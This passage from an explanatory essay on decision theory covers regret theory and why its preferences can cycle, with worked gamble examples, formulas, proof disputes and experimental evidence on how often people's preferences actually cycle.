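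Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that the economist and the philosopher can each earn 10 by working hard or 6 by taking it easy, and that hard work costs 5 in effort. They compare only their earnings. Every point by which one earns less than the other would have costs an extra half point, and every point by which he earns more adds a tenth. The economist then faces these totals:

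| What he thinks the philosopher would have done | If he works hard | If he takes it easy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worked hard | 5 | 4 |
| Taken it easy | 5.4 | 6 |

He and the philosopher each do best by matching the other's effort, so there are two equilibria, one in which both work hard and one in which both take it easy. Which one he ends up in depends on what sort of person he thinks he is. If he thinks he would have been a hard-working philosopher, he finishes with 5, although he could have had 6 by thinking of himself as lazy. Krähmer and Stone make the same point about a lawyer who believes he would have worked hard as a consultant.

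The model also predicts how regret about one decision affects the next. If a second, similar decision matters little, people may stick with their first choice even after bad news about it, because switching would show them what they had missed. If the two decisions matter equally, people switch more readily than they would without regret, to make up for what they turned down the first time.

Assuming that each self's beliefs are correct is a strong assumption. The economist never finds out what he would have been like as a philosopher, so experience can't correct a wrong guess, and he might well comfort himself by imagining that he would have been a lazy one. Krähmer and Stone accept that their equilibrium may be too demanding.

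### When the change does not depend on the choice

Changes like the office worker's afternoon hunger happen whatever the person chooses, so some of the arithmetic is easier. Suppose someone is deciding whether to join a choir for a year. When rested, they rate joining 8 and not joining 3. When tired, they rate joining 2 and not joining 5. If they join, their measured regret is 0 when rested and 3 when tired. If they don't, it is 5 when rested and 0 when tired.

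In the marriage example, regret and satisfaction led to different advice. Here they can't, provided that we give each mood a fixed weight and take averages. Let $w_c$ be the weight of setting *c* and $u_c(a)$ the rating of option *a* in that setting. The average regret of *a* is

$$\sum_c w_c \max_b u_c(b) \;-\; \sum_c w_c\, u_c(a)$$

The first sum is the same whichever option the person takes, because they will go through the same moods either way. So the option with the least average regret is always the one with the highest average rating. But a person deciding about marriage is also deciding which self will rate the options, so the first sum changes with the choice.

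The dispute is therefore about the weights. If the tired mood weighs less than 5/8, the person should join the choir, and otherwise they should not. Someone who doesn't want to assign weights could use a minimax-regret rule, which compares the worst regrets, 3 for joining and 5 for not joining, and so favors joining.

Standard decision theory, as Villiger describes it, uses only the preferences a person has when choosing. So the person would join if asked on a Sunday morning and refuse if asked late on a Thursday. This is a poor way to decide, because the decision covers a year of Thursdays.

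It seems better to ask how the person will feel when the outcome arrives. In Pettigrew's example, Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety, and it's hard to see why his present enthusiasm should decide the matter. Psychologists often produce preferences in the laboratory that depend on how a question is worded. This approach gives those preferences little weight too, because nobody has to live with the outcome in the setting where the question was asked. But the approach works less well when an outcome spans several settings. The singer may be tired at every rehearsal and still be delighted, on rested days, to belong to a choir.

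Others would trust the preferences the person has when thinking most clearly. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), distinguish preferences that change because a person has learned something from preferences that change more fundamentally. A tired person who has forgotten that they always enjoy singing once they start is making a mistake, so we can discount their preference, but a tired person may simply care more about rest, which is not a mistake. Being rested is not enough to make someone the better judge, because rested people can make mistakes too, such as forgetting how bad it feels to go out when exhausted.

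Pettigrew's approach would count the person's preferences in every setting. The rested and tired selves share nearly all their memories and most of their values, so his reasons for giving selves unequal weights hardly apply. The natural choice is to weight each self by how much of the year the person spends in that state.

Finally, there may be no single answer. Moreno (2025) discusses a person who favoured an adventurous life when young and a quiet one when old, and argues that how well off someone is at a time is several separate questions. Applied to the choir, this would mean reporting the regret for each mood without giving an overall answer. Bykvist objects to a similar proposal for the marriage case because people want to know what is good for them, not just what is good relative to one attitude or another. The singer would want to know this too, since they have to either join or not.

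Ignoring regrets that pass with the mood, as some people suggest, would also rule out the regret of not joining, because the rested mood passes too. Krähmer and Stone leave passing regrets out of their model by placing all regret at a final moment when the person looks back, but they do this for simplicity and don't argue that passing regrets are unimportant.

On a Thursday when the singer is tired, they may wish only that they were at home that evening, while still being glad about the year as a whole. The regret is then one unpleasant part of the year, to be weighed against the pleasant parts, and it gives them little reason to think they should not have joined. But if their view of the whole year reverses whenever they are tired, they have no settled view for us to rely on, and we again have to choose weights.

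## How regret theory produces preference cycles

The student's preferences formed a cycle before she gave any thought to regret. Regret theory describes people whose preferences over risky options can cycle because they try to avoid regret. They can easily rank outcomes from best to worst, but they don't want to find out later that another choice would have turned out better.

David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published regret theory in 1982 (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2014, *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*). They offered it as an alternative to expected utility theory, in which a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total. In regret theory, an option's value depends on what else the person could have chosen, whereas its expected utility does not.

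### From a feeling to a formula

The theory starts from choiceless utility, *u(x)*, which is the value an outcome *x* would have for a person if it simply came to them without any choice on their part. Choosing adds a comparison. Someone who picks gamble A and gets *x*, when gamble B would have paid *y*, rejoices if *x* is better and feels regret if *y* is. Loomes and Sugden represent this feeling by a function *R* of the difference in choiceless utility, so the result is worth

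$$u(x) + R\big(u(x) - u(y)\big)$$

Had the person picked B, the result would have been worth *u(y) + R(u(y) − u(x))*. Write *d* for *u(x) − u(y)*. In this state of the world, picking A is then better than picking B by

$$Q(d) = d + R(d) - R(-d)$$

If *A(s)* and *B(s)* are what the gambles pay in state *s*, and *p(s)* is the probability of that state, the person strictly prefers A to B exactly when

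$$\sum_s p(s)\, Q\big[u(A(s)) - u(B(s))\big] > 0$$

Swapping the two gambles reverses the sign of every term, so *Q(−d) = −Q(d)*. The rule gives the same choices as expected utility theory if the graph of *Q* is a straight line, but it can give different ones if *Q* gives large differences more than proportional weight.

Bell's version could produce such a *Q*. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, write it with utility equal to money and *R(d)* = 1 − e^(−λd), where λ is positive. Rejoicing then levels off, but regret grows faster and faster as the shortfall increases. With λ at 0.003, a difference of $1,000 counts as about 1,020 and $3,000 as about 11,100.

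This helps explain a well-known pattern of choices. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Expected utility theory can't allow both, because the second choice is the first with every probability of winning divided by four. In Bell's version, someone who gambles in the first choice has a 20% chance of ending up $3,000 short, which adds about 2,220 against gambling, and an 80% chance of ending up $1,000 ahead, which adds only about 816 in favor, so they take the sure money. In the second choice, if the two draws are independent, the largest term comes from winning $4,000 when the other gamble would have paid nothing, so they choose the chance of $4,000.

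Peter Fishburn derived a closely related theory from axioms about preference, without assuming regret. It replaces *Q[u(x) − u(y)]* with a more general function of the two outcomes, which changes sign when they swap places. Cycles arise in much the same way mathematically in both theories, so regret may not be the cause of a cycle that fits the formula.

### Three gambles that form a cycle

Bikhchandani and Segal (2021) report in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large* that a significant number of people made choices that formed a cycle in an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden. The experiment used the following gambles.

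| Gamble | State 1 (probability 0.3) | State 2 (probability 0.3) | State 3 (probability 0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Consider a gambler with *u(x)* = *x*^0.8 and *Q(d)* = *d*^1.5 for positive differences, mirrored for negative ones. Her choiceless utilities for 18, 8, 4 and 0 are about 10.10, 5.28, 3.03 and 0. Between 8 and 0, for example, the difference is 5.28, which counts as 5.28^1.5, or 12.13. The three comparisons are:

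- B over A: 0.3 × (−10.58) + 0.3 × 12.13 + 0.4 × 0 ≈ 0.46
- A over C: 0.3 × 18.78 + 0.3 × (−5.28) + 0.4 × (−5.28) ≈ 1.94
- C over B: 0.3 × (−3.37) + 0.3 × (−3.37) + 0.4 × 5.28 ≈ 0.09

All three totals are positive, so she prefers B to A, A to C, and C to B. The totals are pairwise margins, and they differ a lot. She would swap C for A much more eagerly than B for C.

The cycle comes from the curvature of *Q*, not from her attitude to money. If *Q* were a straight line, she would rank the gambles by expected utility and have no cycle. The expected utilities are about 3.17 for B, 3.031 for C and 3.029 for A.

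With the curved *Q*, the gambler gives a big difference more weight than the smaller differences that make it up combined. Economists call this regret aversion. In state 1, A pays 18 and C pays 4, and this difference counts as 18.78. If we go from 18 to 4 in two steps, through B's 8, the steps count as 10.58 and 3.37, which add up to only 13.95. In state 2, the difference between B's 8 and A's 0 counts as 12.13, but the two steps through C's 4 add up to 8.65.

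If *Q* were linear, each big difference would count for exactly as much as the smaller differences that make it up. The margins of B over A, A over C and C over B would then add up to zero, so they couldn't all be positive. Here they add up to about 2.49, entirely because *Q* gives extra weight to the big differences in states 1 and 2. A positive sum allows all three margins to be positive but doesn't guarantee it. A gamble with a much higher expected utility than the other two would usually still beat both.

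Regret theory cannot explain the student's cycle if she knows how each subject would turn out. There is then only one state, so under the rule she chooses the option with the higher choiceless utility.

### Could a regretful person avoid cycles?

The next three gambles are useful because they offer exactly the same prizes with the same chances. All three states are equally likely.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
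| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 0 | 8 |

In one state, X yields 8 and Y yields 0. Y does better in the other two states, by 8 to 4 in one and 4 to 0 in the other. Y compares with Z in the same way, and so does Z with X, so a gambler who strictly prefers X to Y must also prefer Y to Z and Z to X. With the functions used above, the margin for each preference is (12.13 − 3.37 − 5.28)/3, or about 1.16.

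So she can avoid a cycle here only by being indifferent between all three, which requires the big gap to count for exactly as much as the two small ones together. The same argument works for any three payoffs, so she can avoid cycles altogether only if *Q* is a straight line, in which case she chooses as expected utility theory predicts.

Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) show in *Transitive regret* that regret-based preferences are transitive only if they are expected utility preferences. This holds even when a person can combine regrets and rejoicings over the states in much more general ways than averaging them, so the averaging isn't what causes the cycles.

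Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, found a mistake in how the 2011 paper states the first step of its proof. According to that step, a person whose regret-based preferences are transitive and continuous must be indifferent between gambles that offer the same prizes with the same chances, such as X, Y and Z. (Continuity means, roughly, that preferences don't jump when gambles change very slightly.) In one counterexample, the person never considers any gamble at least as good as any other, or even as good as itself. This person can't violate transitivity because they have no preferences, but they aren't indifferent between X and Y either. In the other counterexample, the person considers each gamble as good as itself but can't compare it with any other gamble.

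Both counterexamples depend on dropping completeness, the requirement that the person can compare any two gambles. The main theorem already assumed it. In *Errata*, Bikhchandani and Segal accept that the first step fails without completeness and restate it with the missing assumptions. The counterexamples don't apply to the 1982 formula, because its sum is always positive, negative or zero, so it can compare any two gambles.

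The restated step uses a notion of continuity that considers only the probability of each prize and ignores which state it comes in. Under that notion, the constant sequence Y, Y, Y, … counts as approaching X. Since Y is at least as good as Y, continuity then makes X at least as good as Y, and the reverse follows in the same way. The step therefore assumes what it was meant to prove, as Bikhchandani and Segal acknowledge. A regret theorist has good reason to reject this assumption, because regret depends on which state each prize comes in. But Bikhchandani and Segal add in the erratum that the theorem still holds under a weaker notion of continuity, and they refer to their 2024 paper, *Continuity and Monotonicity of Preferences and Probabilistic Equivalence*, for the proof.

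Regret does not always produce preference cycles. A person who loses at roulette is unlikely to compare the result with a particular roll of the dice at a craps table they never visited, but they may regret not having played craps. Bikhchandani and Segal's 2014 paper models this kind of regret by comparing each outcome with the whole range of outcomes the other gamble offered. When the gambles are statistically independent, such regret can be transitive without reducing to expected utility.

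Even comparing individual outcomes can work for independent gambles. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, find one family of exponential regret functions that avoids cycles. For these functions, the comparison of any two gambles reduces to comparing a single score for each:

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\, a^{u(x_i)}}{\sum_i p_i\, a^{-u(x_i)}}$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of prize *x<sub>i</sub>*, and *a* is a constant. Since every gamble has its own score, the preferences can't form a cycle. But the result doesn't apply to gambles like A, B and C, whose payoffs all depend on the same event.

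### How far do the cycles spread?

Under the 1982 formula, anyone with one preference cycle also has cycles among nearly identical gambles and among very different ones. Suppose the gambler has a 99% chance of the same prize whatever she chooses, and a 1% chance of getting what X, Y or Z would pay, depending on her choice. The shared prize adds nothing to any comparison, so each margin shrinks to a hundredth of its former size but stays positive. She therefore has a cycle among three gambles that hardly differ. Bikhchandani and Segal (2021) prove that she also has cycles among gambles as far apart as we like.

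There is reason to doubt that people's preferences cycle when a lot of money is at stake. The gap between 8 and 0 may feel significant when the gaps between 8 and 4 and between 4 and 0 do not. This is much harder to believe of 8,000, 4,000 and 0, because a loss of 4,000 is hard to ignore. People also tend to think more carefully about big decisions. With the functions used for A, B and C, multiplying every payoff by 1,000 multiplies every margin by about 4,000 and leaves the cycle in place. If people's preferences do not cycle at such stakes, those functions are wrong for large sums, even if they fit small ones.

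Bikhchandani and Segal therefore suggest applying regret theory only to gambles that are close to each other. Their version allows cycles among similar gambles without cycles among very different ones, if the person doesn't simply average regret over the states. Most experiments involve less than $50, so this matters for anyone advising on pensions or house purchases.

### Choosing from three or more options

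The 1982 formula compares two options at a time, so it doesn't determine what the gambler should do when A, B and C are all available. Loomes and Sugden extended the theory to larger sets in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987). This is difficult because a person with several forgone options could compare their outcome with each of them, with the average, or with the best.

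One way to decide is to require that nobody can manipulate the choice by adding useless options. Suppose someone adds a gamble D that pays less than B in every state. The gambler would never take D, so it shouldn't affect which of the other gambles she takes. It might affect this if she compared her outcome with the average forgone outcome, but not if she compares it only with the best payoff available in each state, because D never supplies that payoff.

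The simplest rule of this kind uses Savage's shortfall, measured in choiceless utility. Let *r(s)* be the best payoff that any available option gives in state *s*. The gambler chooses the option *A* with the smallest value of

$$\sum_s p(s)\, Q\big[u(r(s)) - u(A(s))\big]$$

For two options this agrees with the 1982 formula, because only the worse option falls short in any given state. For all three gambles, the weighted shortfalls are:

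| Gamble | *Q* of the shortfall in state 1 | In state 2 | In state 3 | Average, weighted by probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 12.13 | 5.28 | 5.75 |
| B | 10.58 | 0 | 5.28 | 5.29 |
| C | 18.78 | 3.37 | 0 | 6.65 |

She chooses B, but would choose C if A were unavailable. A's 18 in state 1 reduces the appeal of both B and C, but it reduces C's more because C yields 4 in that state and B yields 8.

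The argument that every option in a cycle gives a person reason for regret assumed that people keep their pairwise preferences when all the options are on offer, but the gambler doesn't. She prefers C to B when those are the only two options, but not when A is also available. So when she takes B from the full menu, she isn't passing over anything she prefers on that menu. She may still feel regret afterwards, because she will wish she had taken A if state 1 obtains.

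The same feature provides a reply to the money pump. If she treated each offer as the only one she would ever get, a trader could charge her a fee to swap B for C, then C for A, then A for B, as with the stamp collector. But once she realises that the offers will keep coming, she is choosing among all three gambles and has no reason to pay to leave B. Loomes and Sugden show that, under their more general theory, a person whose pairwise preferences cycle won't keep trading in a circle for ever and can't be pumped into bankruptcy. This doesn't rule out smaller losses before the person realises what is happening.

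The drawback of this reply is that the gambler's choice between B and C depends on whether A is also available, even though she doesn't take A either way. The nonmanipulability requirement doesn't prevent this, because A is the best gamble in state 1 and so isn't useless. A salesperson who wanted to sell B rather than C could still do so by also offering A.

### Are these preferences really in a cycle?

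Koch and colleagues argue instead that the cycle appears because we describe the options too briefly. "Getting 8 when the other gamble would have paid 0" is a different result from "getting 8 when the other gamble would have paid 4", and a person who cares about regret may reasonably value the two differently. A utility function that takes account of forgone outcomes is called a counterfactual utility.

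The approach works for A, B and C. Suppose that the gambler's regret and rejoicing contribute equally to the curve in *Q*, so that *R(d)* is half of *Q(d) − d*. Instead of three gambles, she has six things to value:

| What she chooses | What she forgoes | Expected value, including regret and rejoicing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | C | 4.00 |
| B | A | 3.33 |
| C | B | 3.14 |
| B | C | 3.05 |
| A | B | 2.87 |
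| C | A | 2.06 |

This ordinary ranking still gives all the preferences in the cycle, since choosing B over A is worth more than choosing A over B, and likewise for the other pairs. The cycle appears only when we drop the middle column and treat both entries for B as the same.

Koch and colleagues prove the general result by applying the standard axioms of expected utility, including transitivity, to full descriptions that cover both what a person gets and what each alternative would have given them. Expected counterfactual utility satisfies all of these axioms. If we then describe options only by what the person actually gets, a menu-dependent translation of the preferences, which includes regret theory as a special case, can produce cycles, while a translation they call context-dependent never produces them.

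Redescribing options can be cheating, as Sandmann warned in the student's case. This redescription seems fair because it follows from what regret is and stays the same from one choice to the next. But it shows only that the gambler's preferences are coherent, and coherent preferences can still be foolish. Koch and colleagues discuss an example by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which someone must play Russian roulette with either a one-in-six or a one-in-seven chance of death. The person gives the one-in-six gun full credit for surviving when the other would have killed them, and gives the one-in-seven gun half credit for the reverse. If the two outcomes are independent, the expected credit is 5/42 for the one-in-six gun and only 3/42 for the other, so the person picks the more dangerous gun.

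Koch and colleagues reply that the same weights can make sense elsewhere. A judge might think it worse to cause an arrest by imposing bail than to fail to prevent one by releasing someone. That seems right, but then we can't use the axioms to judge whether caring about forgone outcomes is reasonable in a given case.

### Is it rational to avoid regret?

Loomes and Sugden used regret theory to describe how people behave, but they also defended that behavior. They argued that it isn't irrational for people who feel regret and rejoicing to take those feelings into account, though they didn't claim that this is the only rational way to choose. Someone who would lie awake over a bad choice suffers the regret as well as the lost money, so they may sensibly accept a little less money to avoid it.

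The economists Han Bleichrodt and Peter Wakker call such regret self-inflicted harm. Their objection is strong in the case of gambles X and Y, which both pay 8, 4 or 0 with equal chances. A gambler who pays a fee to have X rather than Y does not improve her chances of winning any of these amounts. She pays only to avoid the regret caused by her own habit of comparing what she won with what the other gamble would have paid.

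She may be unable to drop the habit, though. People who are terrified of flying can sensibly take the train even when they know the plane is safer, and someone prone to regret could defend paying for X similarly. But this defence depends on what she will feel. The formula counts the gap between X and Y in every state, whereas her feelings may depend on whether she learns what the gamble she turned down paid. The defence also gives her a reason to become less prone to regret, if she can.

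*Attention and Regret* (Vaeth 2026) concludes that regret is the emotional response to outcomes that would best motivate a person to be attentive when deciding. It should be stronger in simpler decisions, which fits the idea that people blame themselves more for getting an easy choice wrong. This is a good reason not to want to be rid of regret altogether, but a weaker reason to pay for X, since a gambler who already knows every payoff and probability has little left to attend to.

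Hayden Wilkinson defends regret aversion without relying on feelings. In a seminar announced by ANU (2024), Wilkinson describes it roughly as wanting the option one chooses to turn out better than the alternatives, and perhaps much better. People with this preference care to some extent about doing what is in fact best, as well as what looks best given their evidence. Wilkinson finds this especially compelling in moral decisions. A doctor might care about giving each patient the treatment that turns out better for them.

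Y pays more than X in two of the three states, so someone who wants their choice to be the better one as often as possible will prefer Y to X. By the same reasoning, they will prefer Z to Y and X to Z. These preferences also form a cycle, but in the opposite direction to the gambler's, because she gives so much weight to the one state in which X pays far more.

The two versions of regret aversion also differ on long shots. Expected utility theory can require people to give up a sure benefit for a minute chance of an astronomically large one, which many philosophers consider fanatical. Wilkinson argues that regret aversion avoids this. That is true if regret aversion means wanting one's choice to be likely to turn out better than the alternative, since the long shot almost certainly won't. But a *Q* that overweights large differences makes the problem worse by giving the astronomical prize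 even more weight. So a defence of the first kind of regret aversion doesn't necessarily support regret theory as Loomes and Sugden wrote it.

Wilkinson accepts that regret aversion has drawbacks, and argues that any plausible way of caring about what is in fact best shares them. Someone who finds cycles intolerable could take this as a reason to stop caring about what is in fact best and judge choices only by the chances they offer. But Bleichrodt and Wakker's objection has less force against Wilkinson's view, because a patient whose doctor chose the treatment that turned out worse is worse off than they could have been, whether or not the doctor feels regret.

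## How often people's preferences really cycle

Regret theory explains how someone's preferences could cycle, but not how many people's preferences do. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that almost all the participants in an experiment had at least one cycle. Two researchers reanalysed the data in 1985, allowing for random error, and found only one participant whose preferences clearly cycled. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) traces this debate through decades of later experiments.

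### How mistakes produce cyclic answers

An experimenter tests for a cycle by asking someone to choose between A and B, between B and C, and between A and C, usually with other questions mixed in. Of the eight possible sets of answers, six fit a ranking and two form cycles, one in each direction. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would therefore produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

People who pay attention produce some too. Suppose someone ranks X above Y above Z but slips with probability *e* in each choice. They give cyclic answers if they slip only between X and Z, or if they slip in both of the other choices and get that one right. The probability is

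$$(1-e)^2e + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

which is 9% if they slip one time in ten. If we ask this person the same question twice, their answers disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). So as long as slips are equally likely in every choice, people with ordinary rankings will give cyclic answers half as often as they contradict themselves on a repeated question.

Early experimenters also looked at the direction of the cycles, reasoning that mistakes should produce both directions about equally, whereas regret theory predicts only one. For Loomes, Starmer and Sugden's gambles A (a 30% chance of £18), B (a 60% chance of £8) and C (£4 for certain), the predicted cycle is B over A, A over C and C over B. For losses, the theory predicts the opposite cycle, which Loomes and Taylor tested in *Non-transitive Preferences over Gains and Losses* (1992).

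But mistakes don't have to produce both cycles equally often. If someone ranks X above Y above Z, one cycle takes a single mistake and the other takes two. With a 10% chance of error on each choice, the first cycle is nine times as common as the second (8.1% against 0.9%). If most people in an experiment share a ranking, mistakes alone can make most of the cycles run in the same direction.

### Regret cycles and the display of the gambles

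*A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo, 2014) puts the rate of cycles at around 20% in two earlier experiments (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991; Starmer and Sugden, 1998). In both, the cycle that regret theory predicts was more common than the opposite cycle.

The layout of the questions might have caused some of these cycles. The original displays showed each gamble as a row, with columns for ranges of lottery tickets. B's £8 took up two columns, each with a 30% chance, when B appeared with A, but a single column with a 60% chance when B appeared with C. People tend to give a prize more weight when its probability is split between several events, an effect called event-splitting. This would make B look better next to A than next to C, and encourage two of the three choices in the regret cycle.

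Starmer and Sugden compared the original layout with one that split each prize in the same way throughout. In the original, 12.2% of people followed the regret cycle and 2.2% the reverse, compared with 11.1% and 3.3% in the new one. These similar figures suggest that event-splitting did not cause the cycles. However, Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, noticed that the two groups answered differently when choosing between A and B, although that question was identical in both layouts. One group may have been more cautious, which could have hidden an effect of the layout.

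Humphrey therefore gave every version to the same 80 people. Each made 60 choices on a computer, which then picked one to play for real money. The table gives the percentage who followed the regret cycle.

| Prizes in A, B and C | B's prize split in one choice only | B's prize split in both choices | B's prize never split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £18, £8, £4 | 13.8% | 16.3% | 8.8% |
| £31.50, £14, £7 | 17.5% | 10.0% | 11.3% |
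| £32, £15, £12.50 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |

No more than 2.5% of participants followed the reverse cycle in any version. In the second and third rows, cycles are rarer when the splitting is constant, as we would expect if event-splitting caused some of them. But when Humphrey compared the individual choices, the effect was statistically significant only for the prizes in the second row. Event-splitting may add to the regret cycles, but many occur without it. Humphrey concludes that regret theory fits the results best, but that how easily people can compare the gambles event by event also has some effect.

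Simple mistakes don't easily explain these results either. Over all nine versions, Humphrey's subjects gave 417 sets of answers that were one slip away from the regret cycle and 206 that were one slip away from the reverse cycle. If all slips were equally common, they would produce about two regret cycles for each reverse cycle, but there were 90 regret cycles and 7 reverse cycles. This is a rough check, because the recorded answers already contain slips and slips may be more likely in some choices than in others.

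### Preference reversal

Sometimes a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they rejected. Suppose someone chooses an 80% chance of £12 over a 20% chance of £50. Asked what each bet is worth to them, they say £9 for the safer bet and £11 for the long shot. Psychologists call this preference reversal.

*Preference Reversal* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1989) tests two explanations for why people choose a safer bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. According to regret theory, they may have a stable preference cycle, in which they prefer the long shot to £10 for certain, £10 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. The other explanation is that people process information differently when they name a price, so their preferences depend on whether they are choosing or pricing.

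The experiments reproduced the pattern using only choices, so pricing can't be the whole explanation. It may still cause many of the reversals that appear when people name prices.

If the person has a cycle, they will prefer another option whether they take the safer bet, the long shot or the £10, and rewording the question won't help. If pricing changes their ranking instead, they can take the safer bet without regret while they think of it as a choice, but they may start to regret it when somebody offers to buy it and they think about prices. The measured regret of taking the safer bet rather than the long shot is £2 if we go by their prices and zero if we go by their choice. We would then have to decide which way of asking to trust, much as we had to decide how much weight to give the singer's tired moods.

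### A test fitted to each person

Experiments might find few cycles because they use the wrong gambles. People differ in how they value money and how much they dislike regret, so gambles that produce a cycle in one person may not produce one in another.

Baillon and colleagues made separate gambles for each of 54 students in Rotterdam. They first found six amounts of money that were equally spaced in utility for that student, running on average from €20 to about €90. They then measured how much extra weight the student gave to large differences in utility, and built 14 sets of three gambles from the six amounts. Regret theory predicts that a student who gives large differences extra weight will cycle on every set.

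After the researchers excluded four confused students, 35 of the remaining 50 gave large differences this extra weight. Yet only 6% to 20% of students gave cyclic answers on any one set, and neither direction of cycle dominated. When the researchers simulated people who followed regret theory but made mistakes, the share of cyclic answers was always above 25%, and it was around half under realistic assumptions.

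The students gave the same answer to a repeated question only 73% of the time. By the rule above, mistakes alone should have produced cyclic answers about 13% or 14% of the time. The actual average was about 10%, so mistakes could explain all of the cycles. A few may still have been real, because among the students with the most pronounced attitudes to large differences, the direction of the cycles tended to match the theory.

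### Cycles or changes of mind?

Someone can also seem to have cyclic preferences because their ranking changes. Suppose a person ranks three restaurants, from best to worst, X, Y, Z on a third of days, Y, Z, X on another third, and Z, X, Y on the rest. They will choose X over Y on two thirds of days, and likewise Y over Z and Z over X. Their majority choices form a cycle, but they have a favourite restaurant every day. This person has context-dependent preferences, and can avoid passing over a restaurant they prefer by going to the day's favourite.

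The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2010 and 2011 that many reported cycles could have arisen this way. Every ranking agrees with one or two of the choices "X over Y", "Y over Z" and "Z over X". If a person's ranking varies but they never make mistakes, the frequencies of these three choices must add up to between 1 and 2. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, the data in many earlier studies often passed this test even when the majority choices formed a cycle.

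*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) shows that the test can fail people whose preferences are consistent and pass people whose preferences cycle. Someone who always ranks X above Y above Z will fail if they make mistakes in 10% of choices between X and Y, 10% between Y and Z, and 30% between X and Z. The rates at which they choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X then add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is above the limit of 2. Someone else would pass despite having cyclic preferences two thirds of the time, if they had each of the two opposite cycles equally often and an ordinary ranking for the rest.

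Birnbaum's alternative is to ask each question twice in the same session and assume that the person's preferences have not changed in between. Any disagreement between the two answers then counts as a mistake, which lets researchers estimate how often people would give cyclic answers if they made no mistakes. Over 30 sessions, 22 people each answered every question 60 times. Fourteen of them changed their preferences as the study went on, and only seven had cyclic preferences at least some of the time, even though the gambles were chosen because they had produced many cycles before.

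The economists David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna originally designed these gambles to detect cycles in the choices of people who pick whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. Their participants produced some cycles of that kind, but more in the opposite direction, as regret theory predicts.

The corrected estimates vary widely. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) estimates the rate of true cycles at 18% in Butler and Pogrebna's study, averaged over 11 sets of gambles, and at 14% in the study of 22 people, which used the four sets that had produced the most cycles. A new study gave the same four sets to 220 students and estimated the rate at only about 3%. Nearly 9% of these students' sets of answers were cyclic, but the students contradicted themselves on 16% of repeated questions, and mistakes at that rate would be enough to make about 8% of the sets cyclic.

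The new estimate comes from ten times as many people as the previous one, but each person did only two blocks of questions. Some of the 22 people in the earlier study developed cycles only after many sessions. Other studies of repeated choices also found few cycles. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* reports that only one person in 136 violated transitivity in both of two related tests, and *Risky decision making* reports very few true cycles, if any.

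### Fast choices that form cycles

We can also separate preferences from mistakes by measuring how long people take to choose. People usually choose faster and more consistently when they have a strong preference, so mistakes tend to be slow. Suppose that, whatever time limit we set, someone picks X over Y within the limit more often than Y over X. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that this person likes X at least as much as Y in any model where errors average out to zero and stronger preferences produce faster choices. If the same method shows that they strictly prefer Y to Z and Z to X, no ranking with such random errors can explain their choices.

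Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied this method to two existing experiments. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each between lotteries. In the other, 30 people made 200 each while in a brain scanner. The method could establish every preference in about 21% of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of these, 19% in the first and 14% in the second were actual cycles.

One participant in the scanner mostly chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425, and the $425 lottery over a 35% chance of $450, but mostly chose the $450 lottery over the $400 one. In many of the cycles, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for slightly better odds, but chose the largest prize over the smallest despite its worse odds. The self-torturer's preferences are similar, since he accepts every small step up but prefers the bottom setting to the top.

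This is good evidence that such preferences exist, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call it conclusive, but the percentages may be too high. The proof applies to a person's true choice frequencies, which the researchers had to estimate from a limited number of repetitions. The participant above chose the $450 lottery over the $400 one about 12 times in 20, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often about a quarter of the time. Also, the 14% and 19% are percentages of possible cycles, not of people. Some of these cycles include more than three lotteries, and a single unusual preference can create several cycles.

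### Few cycles without settled preferences

A low rate of cycles doesn't show that people have stable rankings. Suppose someone compares two gambles by imagining one result from each and choosing the gamble with the better one, then imagines new results for the next pair. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, prove that this person gives cyclic answers at most 8/27 of the time (about 30%), and less often for many gambles. Someone who draws a new ranking at random for every question gives cyclic answers at most a third of the time.

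If the first person remembers the last result they imagined, the order of the questions also matters. For gambles with two possible prizes each, a helper who picks the best order can keep the chance of a cycle to 1/16 or less. But the person never had a hidden ranking for the helper to uncover. Choosing either gamble would not go against a settled preference, so the person would have no structural regret to avoid.

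### From small gambles to larger decisions

Nearly all this evidence comes from gambles for small sums. Bikhchandani and Segal suspect that cycles become rarer when people have more at stake and think harder. Humphrey's subjects gave cyclic answers about as often when the prizes were 75% higher, but even then the top prize was only £32, which is too little to test that suspicion.

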